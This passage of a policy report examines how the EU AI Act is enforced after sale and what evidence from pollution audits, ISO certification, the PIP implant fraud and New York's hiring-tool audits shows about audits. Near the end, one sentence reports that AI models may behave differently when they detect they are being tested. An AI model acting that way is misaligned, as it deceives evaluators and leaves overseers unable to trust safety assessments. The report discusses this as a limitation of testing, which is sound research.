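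If the company refuses to act, the authority can order a *withdrawal*, which stops further supply, or a *recall*, which for software can mean disabling it in the hospitals that already have it. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states.

The AI Act has its own procedure for systems that present a risk, in Articles 79 and 81. It does not apply to products such as medical devices where their own law already has an equivalent procedure with the same objective. The CV tool has no such law, so an authority would use the AI Act. The steps are much the same, but the time limits differ:

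| Step | X-ray software, under the Medical Devices Regulation | CV tool, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The provider corrects the fault | Within a reasonable period that the authority sets | Within 15 working days at most |
| Other states or the Commission object to a national ban | Within two months | Within three months |
| The Commission settles the dispute | The ban stands if there is no decision within eight months of the notice | Decision within six months of the notice |

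The authority must first evaluate the system against all the AI Act's requirements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. If the provider does not correct a fault in time, the authority can provisionally ban the system in its own country. The fifteen working days allowed are too short to collect new data and retrain most models, so the CV company might have to switch off a feature or stop selling in the meantime. The company must also correct the same fault in every copy it has sold in the EU.

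If nobody objects to the ban within three months, it counts as justified and other authorities must take suitable measures too. An objection starts the *Union safeguard procedure* under *Article 81*, in which the Commission consults the authority and the provider and decides whether the ban was justified. If it was not, the member state must lift it. Until the Commission decides, employers in one country might be unable to buy a tool that is still on sale in a neighbouring country.

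The authority must also tell the Commission whether the fault stems from a harmonised standard. If the Commission agrees that it does, *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* requires it to open the formal objection procedure against that standard. A single investigation could therefore change the rules for every provider that follows the standard.

It is less clear which procedure would apply if the X-ray software missed fractures mainly in women. The Medical Devices Regulation protects health, and its procedure may not have "the same objective" as the AI Act's, which also protects people from discrimination. The company would probably have to report the breach under the AI Act, and the authority might have to use Article 79 of that Act for the discrimination and medical-device law for the missed fractures.

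### Systems that the provider calls harmless

Article 80 lets an authority check a provider's decision that its system is exempt under Article 6(3). If the CV company had registered its ranking tool as "preparatory work", the authority could evaluate the classification, find that the tool profiles people, and order the company to meet all the high-risk requirements by a deadline. The company would face a fine if it missed the deadline or had misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

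Authorities can use the EU database to decide which systems to check. But the public entries no longer include the provider's reasons, so officials must ask each provider for its assessment before they can screen for weak arguments.

Article 83 covers simpler failures, such as a missing CE mark, declaration or registration. An authority can find these without testing anything, so they may well make up many of the early cases.

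### When a system follows the rules and still presents a risk

A provider can meet every requirement of the Act and still have to change its system. The European Commission's *Article 82* page covers cases where an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. After consulting the relevant fundamental-rights body, the authority must require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk.

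Such a case could arise because the Act assesses systems one at a time. Suppose the CV tool in the earlier example, which shortlisted 40% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, met every standard. If a qualified applicant applied to five employers whose recruiters chose independently at the same rate, the chance of five rejections would be about 8%. If all five used the tool for similar jobs, and it ranked the applicant similarly each time, the chance could approach 60%. Each employer would be using a compliant tool, but some qualified people would be shut out of a local job market. An authority might require employers to have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs.

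Article 9 at first leaves the CV company to decide what risk is acceptable, but Article 82 also gives the authority the final say. Article 79 takes its definition of risk from Regulation 2019/1020, which covers potential harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use. The authority decides whether a system exceeds that limit, and it can disagree with the company even if the system has a certificate or is presumed to conform.

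Providers could object that this makes compliance less valuable. A company might spend a year following a standard and then have to redesign its product because one national authority takes a stricter view. The objection has some force, particularly for fundamental rights, where two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same figures. The Commission must review every such measure, but Article 82 sets no deadline for the review, unlike Article 81, which allows six months.

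Without this power, though, an authority that discovered a new kind of harm would have to wait for someone to revise the standard, which could take years for AI. It also seems fair that a company in this position has not broken the Act and so should not be fined for its past conduct. The power is best suited to risks that the standards' writers did not foresee. If an authority used it to tighten an existing limit, providers would be unsure what to aim for.

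### Fines and complaints

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each expressed as a sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover:

- €35 million or 7% for using or selling AI that the Act prohibits
- €15 million or 3% for breaking most of the duties on high-risk systems
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized ones. Since July 2026, the lower figure has also applied to small mid-caps for the second and third kinds of fine.

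The list of duties behind the €15 million fine does not name Articles 72 and 73. A provider that fails to report an incident may still have broken its quality-management duties, which the list does cover, and member states must also lay down their own penalties. The amended Act, however, lets the AI Office impose the €15 million or 3% fine for a breach of any provision that applies. The Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for every day it refuses to cooperate.

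Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to an authority under Article 85. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints an "essential contribution" to enforcement. The authority must take a complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation. EU data-protection law goes further by letting complainants go to court if the authority does not handle their complaint.

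Rejected applicants also need to know that they have grounds to complain. Article 26 requires employers to tell applicants that they use a high-risk system, and Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. But an explanation of one applicant's ranking may not reveal that the tool treats a whole group unfairly.

### Who supervises which system

The European Parliament and Council expanded the AI Office's role in July 2026, but left most high-risk systems with national authorities.

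| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| CV tool | The market surveillance authority that the member state chooses |
| X-ray software | Normally the medical-device authority |
| A bank's credit-scoring system | Normally the financial supervisor |
| Face identification for police or border control | The data-protection authority, or another that meets the same conditions |
| AI that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
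| A system built on the same company's or group's general-purpose model | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |

The exceptions for systems built on a company's own model include regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The X-ray company would therefore stay under the medical-device authority even if it had trained its own general-purpose model. An AI laboratory that sold a CV tool based on its own model would come under the AI Office, but employers using the tool would still answer to national authorities. A case about both a faulty ranking and careless recruiters could therefore involve two supervisors.

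A national authority that suspects such a laboratory can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it does, it can enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to give access to the system. It can also close a case by making the company's promises binding. These powers resemble those the Commission has in competition cases, and they are suited to investigating large companies that operate across Europe.

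The CV company might instead build its tool on another firm's model. The national authority would then supervise the tool but might be unable to get information about the model. If so, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant.

Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain information about AI systems. Under the original text, an equality body could request documents on the use of an Annex III system and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the amendment, it requests information from that authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. The new right is broader because it covers any information that authorities or companies hold under the Act, but the equality body now depends on the market surveillance authority to respond promptly. It keeps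 any powers it has under other laws to approach the company directly.

If the documents are not enough to establish whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test under *Article 77*. This may be one of the Act's most useful provisions for rejected applicants, because an equality body may have received dozens of similar complaints and the authority can obtain access to the tool.

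### Which authorities exist so far

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, only eight of the 27 had a contact point on the Commission's list, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). The eight chose very different kinds of authority, including Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer centre and a government minister in Ireland. Spain had created a specialised AI agency, but its designation was one of three still awaiting final adoption.

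By 17 June, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, and 12 more had legislation pending, according to the Future of Life Institute. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that several states still had no authority on the Commission's list of 7 September.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a very different impression. Its total seems to include existing regulators for 38 product categories, as well as financial and data-protection supervisors. Many of these offices know their products well, but the total does not show how many employ anyone who can test a machine-learning model.

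Article 70, as DATUREX reproduces it, requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and equipment. The Commission's list of contacts includes no staff numbers, so the public cannot use it to check whether member states have done so. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate testing centres that advise authorities. Small countries may need these centres most, since they could struggle to hire specialists in medical imaging, recruitment and face identification all at once.

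The authorities coordinate through the AI Board, in which each member state has a representative. In July 2025 the AI Office asked governments to nominate members for a standing group on market surveillance (*Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups*, 2025). According to Brinsa, the agenda for the Board's meeting on 17 September 2026 included enforcement priorities, recent incidents and cooperation between authorities. The Board can advise but cannot order a national authority to open a case. Marcelin notes that researchers are concerned enforcement will be uneven.

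No authority has yet enforced the high-risk requirements, because they do not apply until December 2027. Since August 2026, authorities have been able to enforce the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules. A company that sells software for reading employees' emotions at work could already face an investigation. As of early December 2026, no authority appeared to have publicly announced a fine or withdrawal under the Act.

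### Can surveillance make up for self-assessment?

Supporters of self-assessment can argue that checks after sale replace those a notified body would otherwise make before it. Providers get their products to market quickly, and authorities concentrate on the few that cause problems. For this to work, authorities must find a reasonable share of the faulty systems, and the consequences must be serious enough to make other providers careful.

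Experience with older types of product suggests that authorities inspect few products and find many faults. Germany's Product Safety Act of 2011 set a target of one sample a year for every 2,000 inhabitants, or about 40,000 nationwide, across products from toys to power tools. In 2023 the European Chemicals Agency reported on a joint project in which inspectors from 26 countries checked about 2,400 products, fewer than 100 per country on average. About 18% broke EU rules on hazardous chemicals. When the Commission proposed Regulation 2019/1020 in 2017, it reported that 32% of inspected toys and 58% of inspected electronic products failed safety or consumer information requirements.

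Inspectors target products they already suspect, and some failures are only missing labels, so these figures overstate the share of dangerous goods. But the figures still show that many faulty products stay on sale despite CE marking and the threat of inspection, even when a simple laboratory test can detect the fault.

In some ways, AI systems are easier to police than toys. An authority that tests one version of the CV tool learns about every copy of that version, whereas a toy factory can change its paint between batches. The EU database lists most high-risk systems from Annex III, and authorities can run many tests remotely. A small team could send the same 5,000 pairs of CVs to every registered recruitment tool each year and publish the results.

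But a fine alone may not deter a small provider. Suppose an authority checks 2% of recruitment tools a year and detects serious bias in half the biased tools it checks, so that a biased tool has a 1% chance of being caught each year. If the CV company has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine is €300,000, and the expected fine is at most €3,000 a year. Proper bias testing might cost €50,000. If having the tool withdrawn from the market would cost the company €8 million in sales, the expected loss would be €80,000 a year, enough to justify the testing. Authorities would therefore have to be willing to withdraw products, and companies would have to believe that they would do so.

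Surveillance should work better for the X-ray software, because hospitals keep records, the medical-device authorities already handle incident reports, and a notified body will have examined the software before sale. The CV tool has none of these advantages. The exemption for systems on sale before December 2027 further weakens surveillance of recruitment tools.

Checks after sale could make up for much of what self-assessment lacks if authorities routinely tested recruitment tools instead of waiting for complaints. But several countries were still appointing their authorities in September 2026, so those authorities may not be ready to do this by December 2027.

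## How well have audits and certificates worked so far?

The AI Act's checks have no track record yet, but audits and certificates have a long one in pollution control, workplace safety and medical devices. New York City has also required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

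Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their two-year trial covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
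- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. In the first year this was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate earned 52,500.

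The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these factories to check the ordinary audits. For particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of readings were over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

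Factories in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly on the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms. But some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

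The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading was only slightly too high, so a factory just over the limit had little reason to clean up, even with an honest auditor.

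The factories received all the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay is of little use if nobody checks the work, and re-checks deter little if a lenient auditor can expect to be hired again. With a 20% chance of a re-check for each reading, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance of having at least one repeated.

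Under Gujarat's old system, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, perhaps because a firm known to be lenient could easily find other clients. The Medical Devices Regulation has a similar three-year limit for lead auditors.

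In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved a reform based on the trial, and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed fee. The researchers tentatively estimated that the trial's changes cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the effects could weaken over time, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

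Auditors in richer countries may have more to lose from a scandal, but they have similar incentives. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

### Do certified companies get better results?

The Gujarat auditors were supposed to measure pollution, so researchers could check their readings directly. A management-system auditor mainly examines how a company works, so researchers have to compare what later happens at certified and uncertified companies to find out whether management-system certificates matter.

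This comparison is difficult because better-run companies are more likely to seek certification. If the CV company has excellent engineers, it may easily get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and also receive few complaints. The certificate would then be a sign of good engineering that the company already had.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, tried to address this problem by matching. They studied ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. They estimated each company's likelihood of adopting the standard from its characteristics, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had been about equally likely to adopt it.

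The companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much more likely to stay in business. Among the survivors, sales, jobs and average pay also grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching can only account for differences that the researchers measured. If a company hired an ambitious new manager who both applied for the certificate and made the factory safer, the researchers could wrongly credit ISO 9001 with the improvement.

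ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so even a small effect on injuries would be interesting. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) suggests that such an effect could occur because a voluntary programme that changes a firm's internal practices can have effects beyond its own goals. For instance, a company that investigates every defective product may also notice a dangerous machine.

In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certification companies' records with US government injury data to study OHSAS 18001, a standard that does aim to reduce injuries. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer than others, and certification then reduced their injuries by about a fifth. The certificate therefore helps buyers find safer suppliers, and certification also seems to make those suppliers safer.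 But if a government made certification compulsory, buyers could no longer use the certificate to identify the companies that would have volunteered for it.

Studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, also suggest that certification has some effect. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared around 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The comparison adjusted for each facility's past emissions and violations, and used a statistical model of the decision to get certified. That model still relies on assumptions about why facilities seek certification.

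An average can hide large differences between certificate holders. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Boiral studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that they often adopted the standard superficially, with documents that had little connection to daily work. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann found that certified facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental results than those that implemented it poorly. Both hold the same certificate, so a customer cannot tell them apart without asking for more information.

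No comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 seems to have been published, though a small one could have escaped notice. The certificates are still new and few, and researchers have no records of wrongful rejections by hiring tools like those that exist for injuries or emissions. They could start by testing hiring tools from certified and uncertified companies on the same CVs, before and after certification. Evidence from older standards makes it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 helps companies that take it seriously, but it doesn't show how much.

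### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. From 1997, the German testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, approving and monitoring its quality system under the medical-device law of the time. After the EU moved breast implants to the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also examined the file describing the implants' design.

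According to that file, PIP filled its implants with an approved medical-grade gel. In fact, the company filled many of them with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Before each audit, staff hid the unapproved materials and prepared records that showed only the approved gel.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, always by appointment. In that period it did not inspect the company's business records or have the implants examined. Purchase records might have exposed the fraud. For example, a company that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices showed only five tonnes of the approved gel, an auditor would have reason to ask whether it was using another kind.

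The fraud came to light after surgeons in France reported an unusual number of ruptures. In March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory, found the unapproved gel and stopped sales. In December 2011 the French government advised about 30,000 women to have their implants removed as a precaution. A British expert review in 2012 found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a greater long-term health risk.

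A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. The responsibility of the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was harder to decide. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued it for €40,000, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but it left national law to determine when patients could claim compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In another case in 2020,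 the same court accepted that patients could, in principle, sue a notified body.

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that it had. The company has maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it. Even if both claims are true, the system left patients unprotected because the rules required so little direct examination of the product.

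The EU changed those rules in two stages. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits, test samples, and compare the materials a company buys with the products it makes. It also tightened the supervision of notified bodies, with joint assessments by experts from several countries. The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory. In these audits, the notified body must test a sample of devices or of items from the production process. For the highest-risk devices, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities of materials match the quantities of finished devices.

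The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies does not require unannounced audits. A face-identification company could therefore prepare for each visit, as PIP did when it hid its gel. It might show the assessor a carefully tested version of its software and sell customers a different one. Assigning auditors at random would not prevent this, because the deception, like PIP's, would not depend on a lenient auditor. To detect it, an assessor would need to obtain the software from a customer without warning the company, and compare its results with those of the approved version.

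### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the closest real test of compulsory audits for tools like the invented CV-screening system. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

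The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group to get an *impact ratio*. In the earlier example, the CV tool's ratio for women was 0.75, below the US guideline of four-fifths, or 0.8. New York's audit has no minimum passing ratio, however. The employer must publish the ratio and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

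The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer decides whether any of these applies. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gives it more weight would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and contacted the employers. In total, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

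These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have decided that their tools fell outside the law, and some may have sent notices only to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but cannot tell which of the others were required to.

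The audits that employers published looked reassuring, with only nine impact ratios below 0.8 in 386 measurements. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then decided not to publish the results.

Employers had a reason not to publish poor results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Breaking the city's law costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, and a company that uses such a tool but publishes nothing is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't use one. The pattern is consistent with employers withholding bad results, but Wright and colleagues could not prove that they were.

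### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

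In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is less reassuring than the earlier count of nine in 386, but the two figures measure different things. Each audit contains many ratios, so a few low ones can affect a large share of audits.

Missing information made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the CV tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.90, and another 20 applicants do not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 45 out of 120 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If the tool selected all 20 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

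Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for the audits that gave the necessary numbers. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to have all belonged to one group, so the researchers also repeated the calculation assuming that they had the same mix of sex and race as the known applicants. The share then fell to 28%, which is still a lot of doubt for an audit whose main purpose is to report these ratios.

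Some audits hardly tested the tool. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there is too little data from real hiring, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the scores for invented applicants came from a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, whatever the real tool does. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring.

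Most of these problems did not involve breaking the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city left much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who wanted to please a client could often do so without reporting false numbers.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department that handles complaints. Timko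 and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI, a consultancy that carries out these bias audits.

DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the method. DCWP had a formal procedure for these reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it did not follow the procedure or ask for help.

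Lack of expertise was part of the problem. DCWP told the city council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. The 32 companies also came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so even a perfect review would not have found an employer that had ignored the law completely.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate why it received so few complaints. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, which seems likely for employers that publish audits, though those that publish nothing may still face little risk of it.

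### Which features made a difference, and would they work for AI?

The strongest evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, where researchers assigned factories to the new audit system at random. The AI Act comes closest to that arrangement for AI systems under the AI Office, where the Commission assigns the notified body, although the provider still pays. Factories also pay under Gujarat's statewide scheme, but nobody has tested that version in a comparable trial. Payment by the company seems likely to do less harm when the company cannot choose its assessor or negotiate the fee.

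Assigning assessors to AI companies would be harder, because someone assessing X-ray software may need weeks to understand it, while a pollution auditor can take a sample on the first day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. The assessor's competence also matters more, since choosing randomly between two notified bodies helps little if neither can test a face-matching model.

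Re-checks should be easier for AI than for factories. A factory's chimney emissions change from day to day, but a second laboratory can run the same version of a model on the same data and should get almost the same result. The Comptroller's review shows that a re-check can find a lot, even when it covers only documents.

But Gujarat's pollution auditors measured pollution against a fixed limit using a standard method, so a re-check could show that a reading was false. Someone re-checking a New York bias audit could confirm that the auditor had divided two numbers correctly and still miss that the data came from other employers. To apply Gujarat's system to hiring tools, regulators would first have to specify the data and the measures. The unfinished European standards on bias and accuracy could specify both, if they leave auditors less discretion than New York's rules do.

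Publication has a weaker record. In New York, applicants could rarely find the audits, and employers could avoid publishing bad ones. Even in Gujarat, where audits went to the regulator, roughly 30% of factories submitted none in each year of the trial, with no significant difference between the old system and the new. The researchers found signs that, under the old system, the dirtiest plants were the least likely to submit one.

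The EU database partly addresses this problem by giving authorities a starting list of recruitment tools, which New York did not have. Providers that never register will be missing from the list, but an authority could look for them by asking large employers which tools they use.

An audit also needs consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution when honest reports exposed them to closure, but those slightly over the limit changed little. In New York, an employer with a biased tool could face more legal trouble for publishing an honest audit than for publishing none. European authorities will be able to demand test results and withdraw a biased tool from the market, so keeping results private would not protect a provider in the same way.

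## Why can a certified system still be unsafe, and what evidence would show more?

Suppose an assessor is honest and competent, and the provider neither chose it nor set its fee. A buyer who reasons from "certified" to "safe" still relies on five premises:

1. The assessor examined the system that the buyer will use.
2. The requirements cover the ways in which the system could do harm.
3. The tests measure what they claim to measure.
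4. The test sample was large and varied enough.
5. Nothing important has changed since the assessment.

The conclusion depends on all five. If a buyer is 90% sure of each and the doubts are unrelated, the buyer should be only about 59% sure that all five hold. If one fails, the system may still be safe, but the certificate is no longer good evidence that it is.

### Did the assessor examine this system?

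An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually doesn't show that a particular AI system is safe, because the auditors examine how the company manages AI. Anthropic holds one, but a hospital cannot learn from it how often the Claude models give wrong medical advice.

A product test can have a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating part of a system, or a simplified version of it, as the whole. A laboratory might test the face-matching algorithm on sharp, well-lit photographs. The stadium uses the same algorithm with old cameras, a long list of banned visitors, and staff who have 20 seconds to check each match. The error rate at the stadium could be much higher than the laboratory's figure, even if that figure is correct for the algorithm.

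It also matters which version is in use. A hospital that installs the X-ray software on its own computers can compare the version number with the one on the certificate, but an employer that uses the CV tool through a website may not notice when the provider replaces the model.

### Do the requirements cover the harm?

The European standards may let providers set many of their own limits, so a system could pass because its provider chose a limit that was too lenient. Lawmakers evidently did not expect the requirements to cover every harm, since Article 82 of the EU AI Act lets authorities act against a system that complies but still presents a risk.

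The harm also depends partly on how people use the system. Suppose that out of 100 tumours, the X-ray software misses 15 and a radiologist working alone misses 20. If the radiologist reads every image carefully and the two make unrelated mistakes, together they miss only three. The real figure would probably be higher, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. If the radiologist looks closely only at the images the software marks, together they miss at least 15.

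An assessor can check that the software's design lets people oversee it, as Article 14 requires, but cannot visit every hospital that will buy it or predict how carefully radiologists who have relied on it for a year will read the images it doesn't mark.

### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Tests of medical imaging models can lack it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it.

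In the study, the model scored an image with a collapsed lung higher than one without in 87% of comparisons. The figure was 94% when the patient with the collapsed lung had a drain to treat it, but only 77% when the patient did not. Doctors most need help with untreated patients, for whom the overall figure was much too high.

A test also needs *ecological validity*, meaning its results carry over to real conditions. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two American hospital systems. The model scored 0.93 on new images from the same two systems but 0.82 on images from a third, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. One explanation is that pneumonia was far more common at one of the two original hospitals, so the model could do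 well partly by recognising where an image came from.

Tests of language models also have weaknesses. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks used to compare models. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness, for which researchers have no agreed definition. A high score on a "harmlessness" benchmark might therefore show that a model refuses rude requests, but reveal little about whether a company can safely let it handle customers' accounts.

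Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a possibility Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

An assessor who only reruns the provider's tests will repeat these mistakes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria. An assessor of the X-ray software could ask for separate results for patients with and without drains, even if the company had never thought to separate them.

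### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the face-identification company wants to show that its software wrongly flags fewer than one visitor in 10,000. It tests the software on *n* people who are not on the banned list, and the software flags none of them. How low must the true error rate be?

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no errors occur, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. A bound of 1/10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials without an error.

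A test on 5,000 people with no wrong flags shows only that the rate of wrong flags is probably below one in 1,700. If a test on 30,000 people produced one wrong flag, the bound would be about one in 6,300. With one error, the company would need to test about 47,400 people to support its original claim.

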